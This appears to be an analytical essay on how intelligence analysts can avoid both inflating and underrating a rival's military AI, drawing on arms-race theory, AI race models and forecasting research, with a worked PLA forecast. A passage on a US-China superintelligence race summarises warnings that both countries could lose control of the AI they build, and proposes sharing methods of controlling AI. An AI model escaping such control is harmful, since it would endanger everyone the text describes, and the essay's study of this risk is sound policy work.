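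Fear of a rival can also lead a military to field weapons before they are ready. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, writing for the RAND Corporation in 2018, argued that the riskiest period comes immediately after AI makes something new possible, when errors and misunderstandings are relatively likely. A navy that expects its rival to have ship-recognition software within two years may skip testing its own software in fog, then discover during a crisis that it mistakes ferries for warships.

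Analysts who think of overestimates as insurance also tend to forget that the rival may react. Buying missiles can make a neighbour buy more, whereas buying fire insurance does not make a fire more likely. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, which Jervis (1978) defines in *Cooperation under the security dilemma* as the tendency of policies that make one state more secure to make others less so. In his 1976 book, quoted in the NonZero Newsletter, he writes that states seeking to defend themselves get "too much and too little". They get too much because they also become able to attack, and too little because frightened neighbours arm in response.

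In Jervis's spiral model, each side sees its own preparations as defensive and the other's as proof of hostility, so each round of arming seems to justify the next. A spiral can also begin without any misjudgement. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* includes cases in which a state knows its measures will threaten others but takes them anyway to protect itself. But overestimating a threat can make a spiral much worse.

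Suppose each of two rivals keeps 200 drones whatever happens, and adds four for every five that it thinks the other has. If both count correctly, each ends up with 1,000. If both overestimate by 10 percent, each ends up with about 1,670, and if both overestimate by 20 percent, with 5,000. If only one overestimates by 20 percent, it ends up with about 1,690 drones and its rival with about 1,550. Its initial estimate of 1,200, which was too high when the rival had 1,000, would by then look too low.

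These results depend on how strongly the rivals react. If each kept 800 drones regardless and added only one for every five it thought the other had, overestimating each other by 20 percent would add about 5 percent to their forces. Historians still argue about how strongly the superpowers reacted to each other. The Soviet build-up of the late 1960s may have been partly a response to American missiles, but Soviet leaders also had to make up for their retreat over Cuba.

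The quantile rule can account for the rival's reaction. If every preparation, needed or not, provokes the rival into doing as much harm as one wasted preparation does, the best level in the navy's example falls from the 80th percentile (1,520 drones) to the 60th (about 1,140).

Overestimating a rival also makes agreement harder. Jervis argues that states are more likely to cooperate when being cheated would do them little harm and when each expects the other to keep its word. A government that thinks its rival is close to a decisive weapon will expect cheating to be likely and disastrous, so it may reject an agreement that would have worked.

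### The cost of being caught short

A government that underestimates a rival may be too weak to deter it. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare describes two opposite models of how misperception causes war. In the spiral model, a state threatens a frightened rival, expecting it to back down, but the rival arms instead. In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions to an aggressor, expecting it to be satisfied, but the aggressor asks for more. Britain and France made that mistake with Hitler at Munich in 1938.

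The quantile rule undervalues preparations that deter an attack. If each preparation brings a deterrent benefit worth half the loss from a wasted one, whether or not it turns out to be needed, the navy should prepare for the 90th percentile, or about 1,900 drones. For the same purchase, a bigger margin can therefore be justified against an aggressor and a smaller one against a rival that is mainly afraid. Planners have to judge which kind of rival they face, even if they think intentions are unknowable.

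Underestimates can also cause the haste that critics blame on overestimates. Before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States had underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority in the American satellite programme. After Sputnik the Americans hurried. Their first attempt to launch a satellite failed in December, and they succeeded in January. A navy that ignores a rival's drones until they appear will probably buy its defences in a similar hurry, and it may lose ships in the meantime.

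Some underestimates do no harm. Errors matter most when somebody is about to act on them. In the 1950s American analysts at various times underestimated the Soviet army, medium bomber force and military spending. Garthoff thinks none of these errors had an important influence on policy, and he says the same of several overestimates from those years.

### Does knowing more about a rival make a race safer?

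Several researchers have built mathematical models of races in which competitors can gain speed by neglecting safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest, in which teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

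A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team chooses the safety level that serves it best given what the others are doing, and they compare three states of knowledge. Their formulas give these results for two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2:

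| What the teams know | Safety level of the winner | Average risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 1 | 0% |
| Only their own capability | Half its capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | Its lead over the other team, up to 1 | 42% |

In this model, learning about a rival increases the risk of disaster when it reveals a close race. Suppose the leading team has a capability of 1.5. If it knows nothing about its rival, it chooses a safety level of 0.75 and accepts a 25 percent risk of disaster. If it learns that the rival is at 1.2, it has to cut its safety level to 0.3, because the rival would give up all safety to win. The risk rises to 70 percent. If it learns that the rival is at only 0.3, it can choose complete safety and still win, and the risk falls to zero.

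When enmity is lower, more knowledge can reduce the risk. When e and μ are both 0.5, the risk is 78 percent if the teams know only their own capabilities and 67 percent if they also know each other's.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that what the teams know is true, but we can use their model to work out the effect of a mistake. If threat inflation makes the leader believe that a rival at 0.3 is at 1.2, the leader takes an unnecessary 70 percent risk of disaster. If the leader believes that a rival at 1.2 is at 0.3, it chooses complete safety and loses to a rival that has taken a risk of more than 30 percent. By the leader's own values, the overestimate lowers its expected result from 1 to 0.3, and the underestimate lowers it from 0.3 to zero. The overestimate is worse for the leader here, but the underestimate could be worse with other capabilities.

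Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, so in their model of two states the one with the lower score can still win. How often this happens depends on the race's decisiveness, m. A state whose score is higher by k has a 1/(1 + e^(−mk)) chance of winning, where e is now the base of natural logarithms. A lead of 0.3 gives it a 57 percent chance when m is 1, and a 95 percent chance when m is 10.

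When luck matters a lot, a state gains little by neglecting safety, so states that learn they are close in capability have less reason to neglect it. States that learn they are far apart compete less. In one set of simulations with high enmity, public knowledge of both states' capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only when m was above about 6. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is safer early in a technology's development and secrecy is safer near the end. They also warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could increase the risk. An intelligence agency that exaggerates how soon a rival will reach a decisive breakthrough could increase the risk in this way, even if it is right about the rival's current strength.

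The paper's historical examples support its model only loosely. It cites the missile race to show that hidden capabilities can make a state that thinks it is behind take risks, but the evidence is mostly about how many missiles America built, not about neglected safety. It also cites South Africa, which built nuclear weapons in secret without provoking its rivals into a race. The paper has only four cases, all hand-picked, so they can illustrate the model's predictions but cannot test them.

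The first atomic bomb illustrates how much a mistaken belief about a rival can matter. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, said in 1947 that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known that Germany would fail to build one. But correcting an estimate does not necessarily stop a programme it prompted. The Americans continued their work after they stopped fearing a German bomb in late 1944.

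*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, examines when competitors would slow down voluntarily. In its model, two firms can change speed at any time, and both face a growing risk of disaster as the more advanced one gets further ahead of safety research. If the risk is high enough, the leader may pause while the other firm catches up. Hidden progress makes such restraint harder, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. Openness therefore helps in this model, whereas it can do harm in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where teams choose their safety level only once.

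Restraint in this model also depends on each firm knowing its position, because a firm that is behind always races. A government that wrongly believed it was behind would presumably race too, and so might end a mutual slowdown that suited both sides.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that would each stop racing if the other did, but fear that the other may never stop. If trust is low enough, they always race until disaster. Assuming the worst about a rival's intentions can therefore destroy both sides, even if the assumption is false. At moderate levels of trust, better monitoring can briefly make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop.

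All these models describe contests in which a disaster would hurt every side, and some assume a single winner. They are of little use for understanding most of what the PLA is buying. Translating documents and managing warehouses aren't races that one side can win, and a faulty targeting aid would mainly hurt its user, unless it started a war. The models apply much better to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

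### Three dangers in a race for superintelligence

In their October 2026 paper on the US-China AI race, Rendall and colleagues warn of three dangers for the United States: China could overtake it, the competition could start a war, or both countries could lose control of the AI they build. The first could result from doing too little, so they do not treat complacency as safe. But they think racing would increase the other two dangers and still might not prevent the first.

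A government that thought its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first, even if the advantage was imaginary. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would strike a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research, but they think clear signs of a runaway advance could change that. Racing would also leave less time for safety research, encourage secrecy and make it harder for the two countries to work together on safety.

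The best argument for racing comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that a healthy American lead would provide time to make AI safe, while an America level with China could not risk a pause. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan works only if China does not attack first and Washington uses its lead to make AI safe, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would do so. Their reply weakens the case for racing, but it does not show that a smaller lead would be safer.

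They also argue that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, and that American talk of a race could provoke it into starting. Their evidence is mostly China's public statements and behaviour, which would look much the same if it had a well-hidden programme. That possibility is a reason to hedge, but treating a secret programme as the best estimate could help bring one about.

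Some hedges are unlikely to provoke a rival. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authority. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing methods of controlling AI in the same way, since no country gains if its rival loses control. The case for sharing is equally good whether China is ahead or behind, though a government would hesitate to share a method that also made its rival's weapons work better.

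## How can an estimate avoid both inflation and complacency?

No procedure will make a secretive army easy to read, but analysts can write an estimate so that colleagues can see whether it leans too far either way. These steps are aimed at the errors that analysts made about Soviet and Iraqi weapons:

1. Ask a question that events can settle, with a deadline.
2. Place each piece of evidence on the stages from stated aim to skilled use.
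3. Trace each piece to its original source, and count copies once.
4. Start from how long comparable systems took to reach the same point.
5. Adjust for what is different about this case, and give a probability with a range.
6. List the assumptions that would change the answer most if they were wrong.
7. Record any dissent, with the dissenter's own number.
8. Score the forecast after the deadline.

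Intelligence reports often make forecasts that are too vague to score. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) give an invented but typical forecast that a country will be "more at risk of widespread internal violence" in the next year. They turn it into a question about whether fighting between two groups will kill at least 100 people within a week, including at least ten on each side, before a given date. This question is easy to score but narrower, because violence could break out between other groups. An analyst may need several such questions to cover one concern.

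### A forecast for the end of 2028

Suppose an analyst in December 2026 wants to know whether a PLA theatre command will routinely use an AI decision aid in joint exercises by the end of 2028. A theatre command is a regional headquarters that directs several services in a war. The numbers in this example are invented.

The analyst defines a decision aid as software that uses machine learning to compare or recommend courses of action, which excludes translation programs and warehouse tools. "Routinely" means in at least three exercises within twelve months, each involving two or more services. A panel with access to secret intelligence will decide the answer in mid-2030, and it may rule that the answer is unknown.

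The analyst has five items: an officer's newspaper essay, two journal papers, a theatre command's request for a prototype, and a news story. The two papers describe the same experiment and the news story is about the request, so the analyst has three separate pieces of evidence. The most advanced of these is the request for a prototype.

Next the analyst looks for comparable cases and finds 30 earlier projects in which a large armed force had asked for new headquarters software. Six were in routine use two years later, which gives a starting point of 20 percent. The analyst reports a range of about 10 to 35 percent, because with only 30 projects the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere in it. The choice of comparison matters a great deal, since fighter aircraft would have given a figure near zero and phone apps a very high one.

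As a check, the analyst breaks the problem into three steps and estimates a 60 percent chance that a supplier produces a working prototype in time, a 60 percent chance that a theatre command then accepts it, and a 55 percent chance that its staff then use it routinely before the deadline. Multiplying these also gives about 20 percent. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because someone who already has 20 percent in mind can easily pick steps that produce it.

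Commercial language models could speed up the work, which would raise the 20 percent, but scripted exercises give staff little reason to rely on new software, which would lower it. The analyst judges that these roughly cancel. The estimate depends most on the assumption that the PLA has no working prototype. If the analyst learned that it had one, the first step would be certain and the chance would rise to 33 percent. A colleague who thinks commanders will refuse any tool that might embarrass them puts the chance at 8 percent, and the analyst records that figure and the reason for it in the estimate.

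Then an award notice appears. A supplier has won a contract to deliver a decision aid to a theatre command. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the notice if the answer is yes ÷ chance of the notice if the answer is no)

The analyst had given such a notice a 30 percent chance of appearing within six months if the answer was yes, and a 15 percent chance if it was no. The first figure is low because a successful project may continue in secret, and the second is well above zero because many contracts lead nowhere. The notice therefore doubles the odds from 1:4 to 1:2, which raises the probability from 20 to 33 percent. The table compares this estimate with those of an analyst who assumes the worst at every step and one who assumes that every obstacle will hold.

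| | Complacent version | Best estimate | Worst-case version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chances for the three steps | 40%, 40%, 25% | 60%, 60%, 55% | 85%, 85%, 80% |
| Before the notice | 4% | 20% | 58% |
| After the notice | 8% | 33% | 73% |
| After six months with no notice | 3% | 17% | 53% |

The notice should double the odds in every version, so it does nothing to correct a bad starting point. An alarmed analyst could easily make the error worse by treating a contract as near proof. If the analyst multiplied the odds by ten instead of two, the worst-case version would rise to 93 percent.

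If being caught unprepared is four times as bad for a planner as preparing for nothing, the planner should prepare once the chance that the decision aid will be in routine use by the end of 2028 exceeds one in five. The chance was exactly one in five before the notice and is now higher, so the planner should prepare, even though the aid will still probably not be in routine use by then.

After the deadline passes, the analyst can compare the two estimates using the Brier score, on which lower is better. If the answer is no, the original best estimate scores 0.04 and the worst-case version 0.34. If the answer is yes, they score 0.64 and 0.18, and the worst-case analyst will seem to have judged better. One result is therefore very weak evidence of which estimate was better, but over many forecasts where the true chance was 20 percent, the best estimate would average 0.16 and the worst-case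 version 0.30.

### Official standards and numbers

American rules already require several of these steps. According to the National Intelligence University, the October 2002 estimate on Iraq used the language of confidence without explaining it. In 2004 Congress ordered checks on how well intelligence reports express uncertainty. The current rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Analysts must state any assumption an argument depends on, consider alternatives, and explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones. They must also distinguish likelihood (how probable an event is) from confidence (how good the basis for the judgement is).

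The directive's scale has seven terms for likelihood. "Very unlikely" covers 5 to 20 percent and "unlikely" covers 20 to 45 percent. In the worked example, an analyst could write "unlikely" both before and after the award notice, and a reader would never learn that the odds had doubled. Such differences can matter to policy. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) quotes Antony Blinken, the former US secretary of state, on why Washington hesitated to give Ukraine long-range weapons. He said that nothing was more serious than a rise in the chance of Russian nuclear use, even from 5 to 15 percent, figures that could both be called "very unlikely" on the directive's scale.

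*Value of precision* reports that rounding numerical forecasts into terms like these consistently makes them less accurate. Using numbers is not new. The CIA recounts that the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976.

Using numbers does not cure overconfidence, however. Friedman had some officials answer in words instead of percentages, and the statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 percent of the time. A little training helped. Friedman randomly chose some officials to spend about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier groups had been, and their average Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the rest. But 0.274 is still a poor score, and nobody tested whether the effect lasted. Nearly all the gain came from greater caution, so the same training would probably have made the Canadian analysts less accurate,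 because they were already too cautious.

There is also little evidence that following the directive makes estimates more accurate. *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether reviewers could agree on which reports had followed it. Fifteen people with postgraduate training in the humanities used a version of the official scoring guide to mark 64 reports on made-up intelligence problems. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the reliability of a single reviewer was 0.37, which is poor. Averaging the marks of three reviewers raised it to 0.61, and averaging all fifteen raised it to 0.90. An agency that has only one person check a report therefore gets a rather arbitrary mark. The mark for "accurate judgments" also depends on how clearly a report states its judgement, and reviewers do not check what happened afterwards.

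### Weighing competing hypotheses

The best-known structured technique is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA analyst Richards Heuer devised to stop people favouring their first idea. An analyst makes a table of explanations and evidence and rates how well each item fits each explanation, from −2 to 2. The analyst then adds up only the negative ratings, and the explanation with the least against it ranks first. Oddly, an explanation with four items strongly for it and one strongly against ranks below one with hardly any evidence either way and one item mildly against.

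Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, randomly assigned 50 British analysts to use analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) or to work however they liked. The analysts estimated the probability that a detained person belonged to each of four tribes, given the size of each tribe and how common twelve traits were in it. Their four probabilities should have added up to 100 percent, but the average total was 154 percent without ACH and 177 percent with it. ACH users were much better at recognising which traits were informative, but their probabilities were off by 26 points on average, compared with 21 for the other analysts, a difference small enough to be chance.

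Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tried a more realistic task. They gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases of graffiti, with tips from informants of varying reliability, and asked whether each suspect was a gang member or a street artist. ACH again brought no advantage. They also describe two worrying results from related work. In one experiment, ACH users tended to count two perfectly correlated clues as independent evidence, the mistake behind circular reporting. Among the 50 British analysts, those using ACH were less likely to consider each tribe's size, much as an analyst might ignore how comparable projects had fared.

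These null results concern how analysts weigh explanations. The researchers supplied the explanations themselves, so they did not test whether ACH prompts an analyst to think of rockets as well as centrifuges. Friedman recommends considering several possibilities at once, since people lean towards whichever one they are asked about. It therefore makes sense for analysts to list the alternatives but distrust ACH's tally of the evidence. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* goes further and urges agencies to stop assuming that an imperfect technique is better than nothing.

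Simple arithmetic helped more. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100 percent, which cut the average error by 35 percent. Also averaging the estimates of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61 percent. But averaging random answers reduced error by a similar amount, so most of the gain from averaging probably came from smoothing out extreme answers.

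### Teams, markets and tournaments

Governments have sometimes set up a competing team, as the CIA did with Team B in 1976, but one episode cannot show whether this works. Some indirect evidence from *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) is discouraging. The study gave specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records, four months and good incentives to persuade each other about threats to humanity, but neither group changed the other's views much. A rival team may therefore reveal where people disagree but do little to settle the disagreement.

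An independent office may help more than a contest. James Noren, a retired CIA economist, writes in Haines and Leggett's collection that the agency's studies of the Soviet economy restrained a general tendency to exaggerate the threat. But he was judging his own agency's work, and we can't know how the threat would have been assessed without it.

There is stronger evidence for cooperative teams. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, ran tournaments in which five university groups forecast hundreds of world events. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), some of whom took part in the winning project, describe it in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*. The project's organisers randomly assigned some volunteers to work alone and others to share news and arguments in online teams of ten to fifteen. The teams were more accurate in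 all four years. Training in probability made forecasters 6 to 11 percent more accurate. More than half of the improvement from training, teamwork and grouping the best forecasters together came from reducing random error. Reducing random error makes forecasts more consistent, but it would not remove an upward bias that everyone shares.

US agencies have also run a prediction market on a secret network, where analysts bet points on future events. Stastny and Lehner compared the market's forecasts with those in 41 intelligence reports on 99 questions. The reports gave no percentages, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. On average, the market's probabilities were 11 percentage points closer to what happened.

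Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, found a problem with this comparison. The five readers had also made their own forecasts, working alone, and these were about as accurate as the market's (a Brier score of 0.194, against 0.188 for the market). The probabilities they inferred from the reports were less accurate, scoring 0.252. The reports may have been worse than the market, or the readers may have misjudged what the vague prose meant. They would not have had to guess if the reports had given numerical probabilities. Mandel proposes giving the same questions directly to ordinary analysts and to the market.

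All this evidence transfers imperfectly to weapons programmes. Questions in the IARPA tournaments typically had answers within 12 months, according to *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) offers some encouragement for longer forecasts. It examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, and found that specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons, though not on changes to borders.

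AI, however, moves quickly. The tournament that Karger and colleagues studied took place in 2022, and 38 of its questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters most of all. Forecasters who are good at resisting hype can be too slow to recognise real change. For the PLA, past projects are a sensible starting point, but an analyst should check whether software now advances faster than it did when those projects began.

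### Secret, sparse and planted evidence

Secrecy harms forecasting tournaments most by making forecasts hard to score. If the PLA never reveals whether its headquarters use a particular decision aid, organisers cannot reward the right answer and forecasters get no feedback to learn from. Organisers could instead ask whether a Chinese newspaper will report the aid's use by 2028, but the answer would depend mostly on how willing the PLA is to publicise it. A prediction market on a secret network can draw on better information, but someone still has to establish what happened.

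Sparse evidence weakens the comparison with past projects. If the analyst had found only five comparable projects, one of them successful, the range would run from about 5 to 56 percent. Averaging many forecasters doesn't help much if they have all read the same three articles. Tournament organisers often push an average further from 50 percent because they assume each forecaster has different evidence. Mellers and colleagues found no benefit from this when forecasters had already shared what they knew, and it would exaggerate the confidence of a group relying on the same thin sources.

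Planted evidence is the hardest to deal with. Much of the case against Iraq came from an informant code-named Curveball, who invented his account of a biological weapons programme. Tests of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) provide little evidence about how well it handles such cases. In the British experiment, for example, the analysts had to assume that the detained person had taken a truth serum.

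A small suspicion of deceit can make evidence nearly worthless. Suppose that a PLA with no prospect of using the decision aid had a 15 percent chance of planting an award notice to look stronger. The chance of seeing a notice when the answer is no would rise from 15 to about 28 percent, almost as high as when the answer is yes. The notice would then raise the best estimate only from 20 to 21 percent. Analysts can give more weight to evidence that would be expensive to fake, but none of these tools will expose a good forgery.

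### What agencies could publish

Agencies could publish much of an estimate without revealing how they know it. For the decision aid, they could give the exact question and deadline, the probability and range, the stage the evidence has reached, and the main assumptions. They could include the 8 percent dissent without naming the dissenter. American agencies already have rules, listed in ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, for "tearlines", sections of a report that officials write for people who aren't allowed to see the rest.

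Publishing even a number alone can reveal that analysts have secret information. If the figure jumped from 20 to 80 percent with no public news to explain it, the PLA would start looking for a spy. Publishing once a year in rounded figures would reduce that risk, though some forecasts would still have to stay secret for years. Publishing a list of the signs that would change the analysts' minds is also risky, because a rival would learn what to hide or fake.

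Past results are much safer to publish. Without naming the events, an agency could announce that it had assigned a probability of about 30 percent to each of 40 events and that 11 of them had happened. Canada has allowed researchers to publish this kind of record, but readers of the Pentagon's reports on the PLA have nothing comparable.
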